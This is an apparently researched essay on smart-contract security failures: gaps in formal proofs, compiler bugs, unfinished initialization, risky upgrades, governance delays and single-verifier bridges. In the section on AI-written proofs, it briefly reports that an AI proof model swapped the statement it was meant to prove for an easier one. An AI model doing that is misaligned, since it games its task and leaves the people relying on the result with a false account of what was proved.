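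Those three faults also came from repairs, or from code that a team had carried over from a repair. Halborn and Dedaub both sensibly recommend having fixes reviewed, but that wouldn't have been enough. Sherlock reviewed Euler's repair, and three firms audited Cetus after the faulty check was in place. A reviewer who sees only the repair will naturally check whether it fixes the reported bug, and Euler's did. To find the new fault, the reviewer also had to know that every function affecting an account must leave it healthy, and to ask whether that rule applied to donations. A written list of invariants would have prompted the reviewer to ask this, and the reviewer could have used an automated test to find the answer.

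## What formal proofs covered and what they left out

A proof covers every possible input, while a fuzzer tries only some, and projects advertise this advantage. Kamino, a Solana lending protocol, describes any verified property as "mathematically guaranteed to hold" on its *Formal verification* web page for users. Certora made a narrower claim in its report on another lender, Silo, whose contracts it found correct "with respect to the formal rules written by the Certora team". If those rules omit a property that users depend on, a valid proof can still leave them unprotected.

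### The parts of a proof

A proof about a contract needs a specification, a model of the code, assumptions about everything outside the code, and a checker. For the imaginary lender, the specification might be the invariant that assets cover liabilities, written as a formula about the numbers the contract stores. Software translates the contract into a mathematical model of how each function changes those numbers. The engineer then adds assumptions, for example that the oracle's price is correct. The checker is a program that accepts the proof only if the formula follows from the model and the assumptions.

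Barry and Kirstein explain in *When Invariants Aren't* that Certora's Prover checks an invariant by induction, as in Buterin's argument about Fibonacci numbers. The Prover first shows that the invariant holds when the contract starts. For each function, it then assumes the invariant holds before the call and tries to show that it still holds afterward. A deposit of 100 tokens passes because it raises assets and liabilities equally. A function that credits an account without collecting tokens could fail. If every function passes, no sequence of calls, however long, can break the invariant.

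When a function fails, the Prover produces a counterexample, a set of stored values and inputs that breaks the invariant. Someone has to check it, because the Prover may have started from values that the real contract can never reach. A pass is more reliable because, unless the Prover has a bug, it shouldn't miss a violation of the rule as written under the given assumptions.

### Valid proofs that mislead

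The rule may simply be too weak. Both properties that Certora proved about Balancer's pools could hold while a trader took other depositors' money.

A rule can also pass because it never tests anything. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* gives the example of a rule about numbers that are both greater than 2 and less than 1. No such number exists, so the rule passes whatever the contract does. A more realistic rule deposits some tokens, transfers them, and checks that the recipient now has a balance, but it uses the same transaction details for both steps, including the attached payment. The deposit needs a payment that the transfer rejects, so no run reaches the final check. According to Certora's *Vacuity*, the Prover marks such rules as verified by default. An optional setting detects them, so anyone relying on a report needs to know whether the verifiers turned it on.

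Engineers sometimes simplify code that is too complicated for the checker. Trail of Bits' *Why fuzzing over formal verification?* (2024) cites a proof about the contract that collects deposits from the operators who secure Ethereum. The verifiers extracted a pseudocode version of the contract's algorithm and proved that version correct. Engineers may also replace a difficult function with a hand-written summary, as Certora did with Balancer's mathematics, and the proof then depends on the summary being accurate.

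Loops cause a similar problem, because the Prover follows them for only a fixed number of iterations. Normally a rule fails if a loop could run longer, but Certora's documentation also describes an "optimistic" mode, which assumes that no loop does. If the imaginary lender's contract loops over a borrower's types of collateral and the limit is three, an optimistic proof doesn't cover a borrower with four types.

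Other assumptions concern the tools and machines around the code. Buterin recalls a 2011 study that found that CompCert, a formally verified C compiler, could produce an instruction containing a number too large for the space available. CompCert's developers had assumed that the next tool would reject such numbers. Smart contracts also depend on compilers, and a fault in the compiler for Vyper, a contract language, led to large losses in 2023.

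### MakerDAO's accounting equation

MakerDAO's DAI is a token meant to stay worth one dollar. Users create it by borrowing against collateral, and in May 2022 about $6.5 billion of DAI was in circulation, backed by about $10 billion of collateral. All DAI should correspond to a debt, owed either by a borrower or, if a loan has gone bad, by the protocol. The developers called this rule the Fundamental Equation of DAI. In terms of the numbers the contract stores, it is:

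*total DAI = unbacked debt + the sum, over all collateral types, of (debt units × fee multiplier)*

The multiplier lets the contract charge interest without updating every loan. It starts at 1 for each collateral type and grows with the fees. At 5% a year it reaches 1.1025 after two years, so someone who then borrows 110.25 DAI is recorded as owing 100 debt units. The amount those 100 units represent grows as the multiplier rises further.

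MakerDAO's developers had known the equation since 2018, and Barry and Kirstein write that people "even believed" it to be provable. The earlier proofs were narrower. DappHub's *k-dss*, the original verification, specifies when each function of each contract succeeds and what it then does. Users could easily have expected more, because MakerDAO's *Formal Verification* included system-level invariants in its description of the verification work and listed the "core system" among the parts completed.

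In 2022, while adapting the contracts for other blockchains, MakerDAO used Certora's Prover to check the equation itself. The check showed that the function for setting up a new type of collateral could break it. This function sets the multiplier to 1 if it is currently zero. In the counterexample, the multiplier was zero but some debt units already existed. With 100 units, the recorded debt would jump from 0 to 100 although nobody had received any DAI.

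The team then found that the real contract could get into that state, because the function that updates fees could return the multiplier to zero after people had borrowed. That function kept the equation true, and so did setup when it ran once, at the start. The developers had in effect assumed that nobody would set up the same collateral type twice. A correct description of each function on its own would not have revealed the problem. Certora's *The Most Comprehensive Formal Verification On Sui* (2026) makes the same point about lending protocols in general, whose solvency depends on how deposits, loans and liquidations combine.

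No money was at risk. Only MakerDAO's governance and contracts it trusted could call the two functions, and governance could already do much worse. Governance actions took effect after a delay, which gave users time to leave. The planned versions for other blockchains were to include a fix.

Even the new check did not fully prove the equation. It assumed that the stored total of DAI matched users' actual balances and that the debt units added up correctly. Barry and Kirstein also argue that the repeated setup is the only way to break the equation, but they base this on reasoning through the code and claim only "high confidence".

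Trail of Bits later gave the same equation to its fuzzer, Echidna, which found a violation in less than a minute on an ordinary computer. The firm concludes that fuzzing finds the same bugs with much less skill and time, and that writing good invariants is 80% of the work. The test somewhat favored fuzzing, since Trail of Bits already knew that the equation could fail, and the firm was promoting a service that writes invariants for clients. MakerDAO had used fuzzing before Certora's discovery, though Barry and Kirstein don't say whether anyone had fuzzed this equation. Still, the quick result supports the claim about invariants, because either method could find the fault once someone had written the equation in a form that software could check.

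### Faults that proofs caught

Certora found a rounding fault in Kamino's lending contracts during work done between November 2024 and February 2025, according to Certora's *Kamino Lending* (2025). It found the fault by checking that no user's action could reduce the value of a share (total assets divided by the number of shares). Arsen explains in *Deprecated, Not Dead* that the contract stored its exchange rate with 60 binary digits after the point and dropped the remainder, so the rate came out slightly too low. An auditor could easily have missed the fault because the arithmetic looked ordinary.

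In a simplified example, a pool holds 1,050 tokens against 1,000 shares, so each share is worth 1.05 tokens. The pool stores the number of shares per token but keeps only three decimal places, recording 0.952 instead of 0.95238. Someone who redeems 100 shares then receives 100 ÷ 0.952, or 105.04 tokens, instead of the fair amount, 105. The remaining shares are now worth 1.04995 tokens each, which breaks the rule. Kamino's error was vastly smaller, but a proof fails if there is any violation, however small.

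After the Balancer attack, Certora said this same rule would have caught the fault. Certora was using it at Kamino more than eight months before the attack, while Balancer's V2 pools still relied on the weaker properties from 2022.

In June 2025, Certora reported that formal verification had exposed a fault in how another protocol, infiniFi, handled redemptions. The firm's summary describes the property only as treating users consistently and predictably under all conditions, so an outsider can't tell which formula failed. Cantina, a platform for audit contests, lists other faults Certora found in infiniFi but doesn't separate those found by proof from those found by reading the code.

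Two older bug discoveries are easier to connect to a cause. At the exchange SushiSwap, Certora used an invariant to find a flaw in one type of withdrawal that could have let an attacker drain a pool. At the lender Compound, Certora used its Prover to find that the code could skip some of a borrower's assets when adding up collateral, so the protocol might seize a fully backed account. Trail of Bits reproduced the Compound fault by checking that users' recorded collateral added up to the protocol's total. The firm also noted in 2024 that it had trouble finding public examples of bugs discovered solely through formal verification. Most of the published successes come from companies that sell the method, but others can at least run a counterexample themselves, and Barry and Kirstein published theirs with the code and instructions.

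### Faults next to verified code

Researchers outside finance had already studied where verified systems fail. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data consistent across several computers, which is hard to program. The researchers read and tested the code for more than eight months.

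| Where the fault lay | Faults |
|---|---|
| Layer connecting verified code to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specification | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

Verdi's connecting layer assumed that a user's request would always arrive in one piece, and the server crashed when it didn't. Chapar's proof assumed a network that never lost or repeated messages, but the developers had connected it to one that did both, so a repeated message could overwrite newer data with older data. Two of the faults in the verification tools could make them accept incorrect programs.

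The absence of protocol faults in the verified systems is a real success for formal verification, since Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for such faults and found many in mature, unverified systems. Most of the faults they did find in the verified systems were in the connecting parts, which were typically a few hundred lines long. Three prototypes are too few to establish a general failure rate, but the study gave developers a good idea of where to test. A set of tests that the researchers built for these parts could detect 13 of the 16 faults.

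A similar fault appeared eight years later in libcrux, an open-source cryptography library from Cryspen. Only some of its modules have machine-checked proofs. According to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), Filippo Valsorda reported in November 2025 that the library produced different keys and signatures on different computers from the same starting data. GitLab's *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025), a security advisory, traces this to an unverified substitute for an instruction that some processors lack. The substitute passed on the wrong arguments, which corrupted later calculations and caused incorrect shared secrets and invalid signatures.

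Symbolic Software, Nadim Kobeissi's firm, reported further faults in Cryspen's libraries in February and March 2026. In one case, a verified decryption routine correctly returned an error for a malformed message, but the unverified code around it crashed the program instead of passing the error on.

Cryspen's chief research scientist, Bhargavan, replied on 12 February. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) limits the company's guarantees to the verified modules. Users must also trust the compiler, the system libraries and the verification tools. Cryspen tests on only a few mainstream platforms, and it doesn't prove that the compiled program is safe from side channels, such as timing differences that reveal a secret. Bhargavan admits writing the faulty substitute and testing it only on machines that never used it.

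Bhargavan also describes an older library, HACL\*, with 245,000 lines of verified source and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code in C. Over nine years, the bugs users found were most often in the connecting code, and the developers twice found errors in their specifications. Bhargavan wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code.

In response, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which refers to Cryspen as CE Labs, reports three errors in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys. The first is in rounding. To round a division to the nearest whole number, a program first adds half the divisor. The specification for compressing numbers divides by 3,329 and correctly adds 1,664. The one for decompressing them also adds 1,664, although its divisors are different. At the coarsest setting, the divisor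 is 2, so zero becomes 832. The second error is a missing conversion between two ways of writing a polynomial, and the third is a statement that 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit.

The running code was correct in all three cases, so Bhargavan's statement holds if "code" means the program that users run. But the errors show that nobody had completed the proofs. Correct code can't match a wrong specification, so a full check of the first two would have failed. According to Symbolic Software, the project's default settings made the checker accept the relevant modules without checking them, while a status page listed them as fully verified. The firm found no automated run that turned on the full check for the module with the 12-bit error. If that is right, Bhargavan was wrong to write that every change must re-verify all the code.

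Symbolic Software makes mistakes of its own. It argues that finished proofs would have shown the code to be correct against the wrong definition, but code can't be proved correct against a definition it disagrees with. It also writes that the faulty rounding formula gives a wrong answer for every input, but the formula is right about 69% of the time for numbers compressed to 11 bits.

By June 2026 the count had grown to 13 faults in Cryspen's libraries, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs, according to *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026). Kobeissi is a party to the dispute, but the paper makes a useful comparison with Amazon's verified cryptography library. The same types of failure occurred in both, but the projects differed in how clearly they documented their scope and whether they ran their proofs automatically.

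### Proofs written by AI

Many of these gaps exist because proofs were expensive, so teams verified a few modules and simplified the difficult parts. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering. Buterin's May 2026 essay describes how this could work. An AI model writes both the program and the proof, and it can work unsupervised for hours because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof. A person then only has to read the statement the model proved.

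Buterin mainly argues that proofs that take little work to produce can cover a whole system. The worst bugs often lie where two separately checked parts meet. People can't keep an entire system in mind, but proof-checking software can verify it from end to end. AI could also remove the need to simplify code for the proof. It can write one version that runs fast and another that people can read, then prove that the two always behave the same way. The evm-asm project is attempting this for the software that executes Ethereum's contracts.

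Buterin's example of a suitable target for formal proof is a STARK, a cryptographic proof that a program produced a certain output. The software is very complicated, but its main guarantee can be stated in one sentence. If the STARK is valid, the program does give that output, unless someone has broken the underlying hash function. A guarantee such as "depositors are treated fairly" is much harder to define precisely.

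In *Crypto's Formal Verification Moment*, Christopher also favors wider use of proofs but warns that code can faithfully follow "a worthless rulebook". The cryptocurrency Zcash had recently patched a flaw that could have let someone create counterfeit coins in its privacy pool. Each private transaction there carries a cryptographic proof that it followed the pool's rules, but that proof gives no protection if the rules are wrong. Making theorems easier to prove also doesn't answer Hirai's question about whether they match reality.

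Buterin accepts that ten versions of Ethereum's software could be provably identical and all contain the same fatal flaw. He again recommends redundancy, such as asking ten friends which properties the program should have and checking it against all of them. Cheap proofs help here, since a team that can check fifty properties doesn't have to guess which two matter most. At Balancer, cheap proofs might have let Certora check the real arithmetic instead of a simplified version, but a person or an AI model would still have had to propose the rule about the value of a share.

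People also have to read the statement the model proved. Buterin reports that Leanstral, an AI model built for writing proofs, once replaced the statement it was supposed to prove with an easier one. The checker can't detect this swap because the easier statement is true. Buterin admits that the essay's example of a finished theorem, about a digital signature scheme, is only just readable.

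## Whether the running code is the code that was checked

Auditors and provers mostly work on source code, but users' money also depends on how that code was compiled, what starting values it was given, and what the team has changed since. Each of these steps has introduced faults, sometimes even when the source code was correct.

### Compilation: Vyper and Curve

The exchange Curve had several pools written in Vyper, a language whose developers list security and auditability among its goals. On 30 July 2023, attackers took more than $70 million from Curve pools, according to Blockworks' *Curve suffers $70M exploit, but damage contained*. The pools' source code specified protection against reentrancy, and a reader would have concluded that the protection was there, but the compiler had left part of it out of the compiled code.

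A Vyper programmer can put a named lock on a function. While that function is running, no function with the same lock should be able to start. The contract tracks this with a stored flag, so functions that share a lock have to check the same flag. Three versions of the compiler (0.2.15, 0.2.16 and 0.3.0) gave each function its own flag. A function still couldn't restart before it had finished, but a different function with the same lock could start while the first was still running and the contract's records were out of date.

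The post-mortem by Vyper's developers traces the fault to a series of repairs. A change in version 0.2.13 made the compiler miscalculate where to store locks, and the correction in 0.2.14 was also wrong. A user noticed the problem when tests for Yearn, another DeFi protocol, failed under the new version. One of Yearn's locks was stored in the same place as its management fee. The developers withdrew both versions and rewrote this part of the compiler for 0.2.15 in July 2021, but the rewrite dropped the check that gave functions with the same lock a shared flag.

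Version 0.3.1 fixed this about four months later. The developer who wrote the first part of the fix thought the problem was wasted storage, "not a semantic bug but an optimization bug". That was easy to believe because the compiler's own summary listed one flag for each lock, which made the extra flags look like unused gaps. The second part of the fix added a missing test, which checks that a call from one locked function to another fails. Nobody warned the projects whose contracts were already running, and the attack came 20 months later.

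Comparing two functions in the compiled program would have revealed the fault. OtterSec's *Vyper hack timeline* describes how people responding to the attack translated a pool's bytecode into a more readable form and saw that two functions with the same lock checked different flags. They confirmed the fault with a test contract of only two tiny functions. An auditor could have run the same test years earlier, but only if someone had thought to doubt the compiler. Vyper's developers have since announced bug bounties that cover every version of the compiler, because contracts compiled with old versions still hold money.

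### Initialization: Parity's frozen wallets

A correctly compiled contract can still be unsafe if nobody finishes setting it up. Parity Technologies offered multisig wallets that relied on a shared library contract for most of their logic. Nobody had finished setting up that library, so on 6 November 2017 a user known as devops199 was able to become its owner and destroy it. The owners of 587 wallets could then no longer move their 513,774 ether, worth roughly $150 million to $170 million at the time, even if they all signed.

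The library was vulnerable partly because Parity had tried to stay close to audited code. Parity explained this in its post-mortem, which is quoted in Naked Security's *Bug that deleted $300m could have been fixed months ago*. Developers at the Ethereum Foundation, Parity and elsewhere had written and audited an ordinary wallet contract. Parity later turned it into a library with "as few changes as possible", so the library kept a wallet's features, including a place for an owner and a function for destroying itself. Both make sense in a wallet that has an owner, but nobody had set an owner for the library.

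The danger came from using nearly the same code for a different purpose, so a line-by-line comparison with the audited wallet might have reassured a reviewer. Balancer's scaling function became unsafe in a similar way. According to Vice, Parity admitted that its new code had had "no formal audit", only internal and community review. Trail of Bits audited other parts of Parity's software, but a footnote in its report excludes the multisig contract.

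Parity had installed this version of the library on 20 July 2017, a day after thieves used another fault to take $32 million from its wallets. Parity later acknowledged that the version that fixed the first fault "still contained another issue", in a security alert reproduced in Crowdfund Insider's *Ethereum Parity Hack May Impact ETH 500,000 or $146 Million*. In August, the GitHub user 3esmit had noticed that anyone could initialize the library and recommended that Parity do it first, "just to ensure no one will use it". Parity considered this a "convenience enhancement" and left it for a regular update.

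The team later acknowledged that it could have initialized the running library by hand. The library's owner field was empty for three and a half months, and reading that field from the live contract would have shown that the library needed initializing. A reviewer who read only the source would have seen that the contract restricted its dangerous functions to the owner, but could not have seen that no owner had been set.

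### Upgrades: Nomad

The blockchain bridge Nomad changed its code after an audit. Nomad advertised itself as "security-first" and quoted its chief executive on social media as saying "We're secure... period". On 1 August 2022, attackers and hundreds of copycats emptied the bridge of about $186 million within hours. Some of them returned about $37.5 million.

A bridge should release money only after confirming that someone has locked a matching amount on the other blockchain. Nomad's contract kept a table recording the proof for each message, and on Ethereum an empty entry reads as zero. The contract therefore had to reject zero as a proof. After an update on 21 June 2022, it accepted zero and so treated every message without a proof as proved.

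The published accounts differ on how this happened. Rekt's *Nomad Bridge* blames the upgrade for marking zero as trusted. So does *Bridge Misconfiguration Vulnerabilities*, by Veridise chief executive Stephens, which adds that the validation code had no bug. But according to *In the Matter of Illusory Systems, Inc*, the US Federal Trade Commission's complaint against the company behind Nomad, the entry for zero already existed, and the harm came from its interaction with the new code.

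Tong's code comparison in *You Could Have Found the Nomad Hack* found large changes to the functions that decide whether a message is valid, which fits the FTC's version better. Which version is right affects which check would have worked. If the upgrade set a bad value, a reviewer could have found it by reading the upgrade's settings. If the value was already there, the reviewer would have had to run the new code with the contract's existing data.

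Tong, who works at Zellic, used the firm's tool for comparing audited and running code. Only 18.6% of the running file containing these functions matched the code the audit firm Quantstamp had reviewed. The match was close to 100% for Stargate, a competing bridge. A low match doesn't prove that the code is faulty, and Zellic, which sells audits, has an interest in drawing attention to unaudited code. But anyone who made this comparison in the six weeks before the attack would have learned that Quantstamp's audit gave little information about how the bridge now checked its messages.

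Quantstamp says that the faulty code was added after its audit had begun. Its June 2022 report did include a finding about a similar weakness, QSP-19, but the two sides disagreed about what it meant, and the auditors wrote, "We believe the Nomad team has misunderstood the issue". That disagreement was still unresolved when the team changed the code, although the finding doesn't show that the auditors had spotted the fault behind the attack, which was in later code. Testing the disputed case would probably have settled the disagreement better than exchanging comments, and the team could have run the test again after the upgrade.

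The FTC alleges that Nomad wrote the June code in response to a security audit. It also alleges that Nomad mostly tested whether the contract accepted valid messages and did not test whether it rejected certain invalid ones. A possible business partner had warned that upgrades "are risky and could lead to unrecoverable funds". The complaint also quotes the same chief executive internally describing the protocol as one that "may have bugs / issues", and the chief operating officer writing that "there are no guarantees of safety".

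These are allegations, which the company is settling under a proposed order, according to an FTC announcement. The order would bar Nomad from misrepresenting its security and require an outside assessment every two years. The agency treated even a vague slogan like "security-first" as a claim about how the company wrote and tested its code.

### Repairs: Wormhole

Wormhole, another bridge, issued tokens on the Solana blockchain that were each supposed to be backed by one ether. On 2 February 2022, an attacker created about 120,000 of them without a matching deposit. CertiK's *Wormhole Bridge Exploit Incident Analysis* puts the loss at over $320 million.

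The Wormhole attacker may have learned of the fault by noticing a security fix on GitHub before the team had installed it. An editor's note in SANS's *Thieves Steal More than $300 Million from Wormhole Blockchain Platform* (2022) describes this belief, which is plausible but unconfirmed. The attacker could also have found the fault independently.

Comparing the newest code in the repository with the running code would have revealed the gap. But this comparison is at least as useful to an attacker, because the difference between the two versions can reveal the fault. It is safer to install a security fix first and publish its source immediately afterward, so that users can still check what is running. Wormhole's team was able to act quickly once money was missing. According to a timeline reproduced by The Bitcoin Street Journal, the team reported the theft at 18:26 UTC and a patch at 00:33,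 about six hours later. By 13:08 the tokens were fully backed again.

A team can deploy a fix before publishing it only if the team can replace the running code on its own. The fix to the Vyper compiler had been public since 2021, but it could not repair contracts that other people had already compiled and deployed. Some protocols require a public vote before any change, which reveals the fix before it takes effect.

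### Governance: Compound's Proposal 62

The lender Compound had such a rule. Holders of its COMP token voted on every change, and approved changes had to wait in a "timelock" before taking effect. According to Blockworks, this was meant to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through and to reduce the founding company's control. BeInCrypto says the process consisted of two days of review, three of voting and two in the timelock.

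Compound's Proposal 62, which went live on 30 September 2021, let token holders change the equal split of COMP rewards between lenders and borrowers. A bug in the new code credited some users with far too many tokens. NewsBTC reported that about 280,000 COMP were at risk, and one transaction reportedly claimed nearly $30 million worth. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said there were "no admin controls or community tools" to stop the payments. Any fix had to go through the same seven-day governance process as the proposal, and users kept taking tokens in the meantime.

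The first proposed response, Proposal 63, would have switched off the rewards. BeInCrypto reports that it passed, but Compound's newsletter lists it as cancelled on 6 October. Other projects that relied on Compound had asked for a fix that wouldn't make their users' claims fail, and Proposal 64 provided one. It passed by 1,037,107 votes to none and took effect on 8 October, eight days after the faulty code did.

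Tally, a newsletter about governance votes, set out the case for shorter delays. The delay protects users from a hostile majority, but a hostile proposal is less likely to pass if a few trusted holders control most of the votes. Shortening the delay for that reason makes users rely on the large holders, which the system was supposed to avoid. Compound could have kept the delay for new code and still allowed someone to pause rewards immediately. The power to pause rewards can also do harm, but much less than the power to replace the code.

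The delay also gave people a week to examine Proposal 62, and they still missed the bug. Testing the proposal on a copy of the live system would probably have helped more than extra time. The developers could have compared each user's unclaimed rewards just before and after applying it, because a new way of dividing future rewards should not increase what anyone has already earned. For a later proposal to correct users' records, the newsletter asked voters to study a simulation as well as the code.

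### Retired code: Truebit and Aztec

Code can also keep running after its developers have moved on. On 8 January 2026, an attacker took about $26 million from Truebit, a protocol for checking computations. Halborn, one of several firms that examined the attack, describes the contract as five years old. The contract sold newly created TRU tokens at a price set by a formula, and under some conditions the formula gave a price of zero. This broke the rule that the contract must never create tokens for free, which a fuzzer could have tested on the running contract.

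Truebit had not published the source of this contract, and Verichains' *Truebit Hack Analysis* notes that its analysts had to reconstruct the logic from the bytecode. An attacker can do the same, and the possible reward justifies the effort. Outside researchers have less reason to spend days on an old contract, so hiding the source probably discouraged thieves less than it discouraged people who would have reported the fault. Without the source, users also couldn't tell whether any audit report described the program holding their money. DL News' *Truebit hit by $26m exploit as attackers increasingly target older DeFi protocols* places the case within a wider increase in attacks on old code.

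Five months later, Aztec lost money from two products it had already shut down. On 14 June 2026, an attacker took about $2.1 million from Aztec Connect, which let people use DeFi services privately. The Defiant's *Aztec Connect Drained of $2.1M Through Deprecated Contract Three Years After Shutdown* attributes the theft to a flaw in how the contract checked cryptographic proofs. The Block's *Aztec investigates $2 million exploit of deprecated payments product* (2026) reported a second loss of about $2.165 million on 18 June, from a payments product Aztec had retired in 2022.

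Aztec Labs had given up its administrative keys to both systems. Rekt's *Aztec Connect* quotes the company's statement that Aztec Connect "cannot be paused or upgraded by us". This protects users because no employee or thief with a stolen key can replace the code. However, the company also cannot repair a fault it discovers, so the remaining users have to withdraw.

A retired product can still put users' money at risk if its contracts hold deposits, though users may reasonably assume that the risk ended with the product. The team can find these contracts by listing every contract it has ever deployed, checking each one's balance, and comparing the results with the list of products it still maintains. It needs to keep warning depositors about any contract that has a balance but no maintainer. It also has to decide who will watch the contracts that can still change.

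### How often upgrades introduce faults

*Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined 57,118 Ethereum proxies with published source code and found that only 583, about 1%, had ever been upgraded. Developers mostly upgraded them to add or improve features. Upgrades to 276 of the proxies changed how other programs had to call them, and the study found 584 transactions that broke as a result.

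They also found 36 upgrades with storage collisions. A proxy stores its data in numbered positions, and the logic contract decides what each position means. Suppose the imaginary lender's engineer adds a deposit limit at the top of the list when writing a new version:

| Position | Stored value | Meaning in the old code | Meaning in the new code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | Total deposits | Deposit limit |
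| 2 | 5 | Fee in percent | Total deposits |
| 3 | 0 | Unused | Fee in percent |

After the upgrade, the lender's records show total deposits of 5 tokens and a fee of zero. Each version works correctly when installed from scratch, so a reviewer who reads only the new code would see nothing wrong.

Since each of the 583 proxies had at least one upgrade, the 36 collisions affected at most about 6% of upgrades. Liu and colleagues also found five proxies open to initialization attacks, with 59 logic contracts between them. Stephens cites the same two figures but describes the sample as "over 83,000 upgraded contracts", more than a hundred times the number that had been upgraded. Neither count includes ordinary programming errors like the one in Proposal 62, so the overall rate of faults must be higher.

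*USCSA* (2025), which presents an automated tool of the same name, gives a much larger number: 4,872 possible vulnerabilities in 3,546 upgradeable contracts, or 1.37 per contract. The tool reported these faults, and some may have existed before any upgrade, so the figure doesn't measure how often upgrades make contracts less safe.

A rare fault can still be very expensive if it affects a large protocol. According to *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (2025), faults related to upgrades typically appear in mature contracts with many users and large balances, while attackers tend to find faults in unchangeable contracts soon after launch. But Nomad was only months old, and Aztec's unchangeable contracts failed years after launch. A long period without an attack is therefore limited evidence that either type of contract is safe, and an upgradeable contract may have spent much of that period running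 code that has since been replaced.

### Checking the running code

To check whether a running contract matches the code that was audited, a user can start by compiling the audited source and comparing the result with the bytecode on the blockchain. This requires a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who uses the same source, compiler version and settings gets the same bytecode. The two should match, apart from a few expected differences such as values set at deployment. Block explorers, which are websites for looking up blockchain data, offer a version of this check. The project uploads its source, and the site compiles it and compares the result. This step was missing for Truebit's contract. With a proxy, the user has to check the logic contract it currently points to and repeat the check after each upgrade.

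If recompiling the published source reproduces the running program exactly, that shows the program came from that source, but not that the compiler worked correctly. Recompiling Curve's affected pools with the original version of Vyper would have produced an exact match, including the broken reentrancy locks. Finding that fault required testing the compiled program.

The next step is to compare the published source with the version in the audit report. The comparison should cover each file and function because, as Tong's comparison for Nomad shows, an unchanged file elsewhere in the project gives no assurance about the one that checks messages. Matching the commit hash alone may not be enough, since the commit named in the report can include code the auditors never reviewed. In a report for another client, Quantstamp warns that the final commit may contain features outside the audit and its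 review of fixes.

Neither comparison covers the stored data, which would have shown that Parity's contract had no owner. To check the stored data, a team can copy the live system, apply the upgrade to the copy, and list every stored value whose meaning or amount has changed. It should be able to explain each change in advance. It can then use the copy to try actions that the contract must refuse, such as processing a message without a proof. Once the upgrade is live, it can repeat the harmless checks on the real contract.

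Some of this work is easy to automate, but people still have to define what counts as a valid upgrade. Offchain Labs, which develops the Arbitrum network, already had a command-line tool for checking upgrades when Trail of Bits reviewed a change to one of its bridges. Trail of Bits' *Custom Fee ERC-20 Bridge Upgrade* (2025) recommended adding a central document that explains which upgrades are valid and what people need to know to perform them.

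Stephens also recommends running a fuzzer against the live contract's current data, as Veridise's product OrCa does. Ordinary tests use settings that the developer chose, so they can pass even when the real contract has different ones. According to Stephens, OrCa finds Nomad's fault with the first properly formatted message it tries, once someone has given it the message format and the rule that unproven messages must fail. Veridise sells OrCa and already knew about the fault when it ran this test. But rejecting unproven messages is a basic requirement for any bridge, so Nomad's team could have written the rule before the upgrade.

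## Settings, keys and outside services

A contract that exactly matches its audited source can still send funds to a thief if someone chooses a weak setting, loses control of a key or relies on a service that supplies false information. Four large thefts between February 2025 and April 2026 happened in these ways.

### KelpDAO's bridge

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents ether its users have deposited to earn rewards. Its bridge lets people hold rsETH on other blockchains, where they relied on the rule that each rsETH is backed by one locked on Ethereum. A later governance proposal for the lending protocol Aave, posted on Goverland (2026), calls this the "cross-chain backing invariant". On 18 April 2026, the bridge released 116,500 locked rsETH, worth about $292 million, in response to a message about a transfer that had never happened. This was 74% of the rsETH in the bridge,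 according to Hypernative's *The KelpDAO Observation-Layer Exploit* (2026).

Kelp had built the bridge on LayerZero, a protocol for sending messages between blockchains. The protocol relies on verifiers, outside services that read the sending chain and sign a statement of what happened there. Each application chooses its own verifiers. LayerZero (2026) explains in its full report on the attack, dated 18 May, that a message passes only if every required verifier and a set number of optional ones confirm it. Kelp had one required verifier and no optional ones. LayerZero Labs, the company behind the protocol, ran that verifier.

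The attackers gained control of two servers from which the verifier read blockchain data and put an outside data source out of action. The verifier then had only false data to go on, and it confirmed the transfer. LayerZero lists five safeguards and how each performed:

| Safeguard | Responsible | Result on 18 April |
|---|---|---|
| More than one verifier | Kelp | Failed, because Kelp required only one |
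| Waiting until a transfer is final on the other chain | LayerZero | No help, because the data were false |
| Custody of the verifier's signing keys | LayerZero | Held |
| Protection of the verifier's data sources | LayerZero | Failed |
| The contract's check of the signatures | The contract's code | Held |

A review of the contracts' code would have covered only the last row. The number of verifiers did not appear in the Kelp bridge's source code, because Kelp set it separately in one of LayerZero's contracts. An auditor of LayerZero's contracts would have found that they correctly enforced whatever number an application chose. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) describes the whole on-chain system as "clean" by conventional standards.

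However, the setting was public on the blockchain, where anyone could have seen that the backing of every bridged rsETH depended on one company's service. A formal proof might also have drawn attention to the setting. To prove that the bridge never releases tokens without a matching transfer, an engineer would have had to assume that the required verifiers would never all confirm a transfer that hadn't happened. A careful reader could then have asked how many verifiers were required.

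Kelp paused its contracts and stopped another attempt to steal about 40,000 rsETH, roughly what remained in the bridge. CoinDesk's *Kelp claims that LayerZero approved the setup it blamed for $292 million* (2026) reports Kelp's claim that LayerZero's verifier had signed two more false messages, worth over $100 million, before the pause. LayerZero's report states that no other transactions were compromised, which is consistent with Kelp's claim only if LayerZero meant completed thefts.

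### The effect on Aave

The attackers used much of the stolen rsETH as collateral at Aave. According to The Block's *Kelp DAO shifts blame to LayerZero for $292 million exploit* (2026), they deposited 89,567 rsETH and borrowed 82,650 wrapped ether and a little staked ether. Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026) says that its contracts were not compromised and worked as designed. The contracts had lent against an accepted token at its current price. But people who had lent ether through Aave now depended on the backing of rsETH, and therefore on Kelp's choice of verifiers, which few of them probably knew about.

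Aave's loss also depended on how Kelp would share out the shortage. Aave estimated that about 112,204 rsETH had no backing and worked out two possibilities:

| Who bears the shortage | Cut in the value of their rsETH | Aave's bad debt |
|---|---|---|
| All holders of rsETH | 15.12% | $123.7 million |
| Only holders on other chains | 73.54% | $230.1 million |

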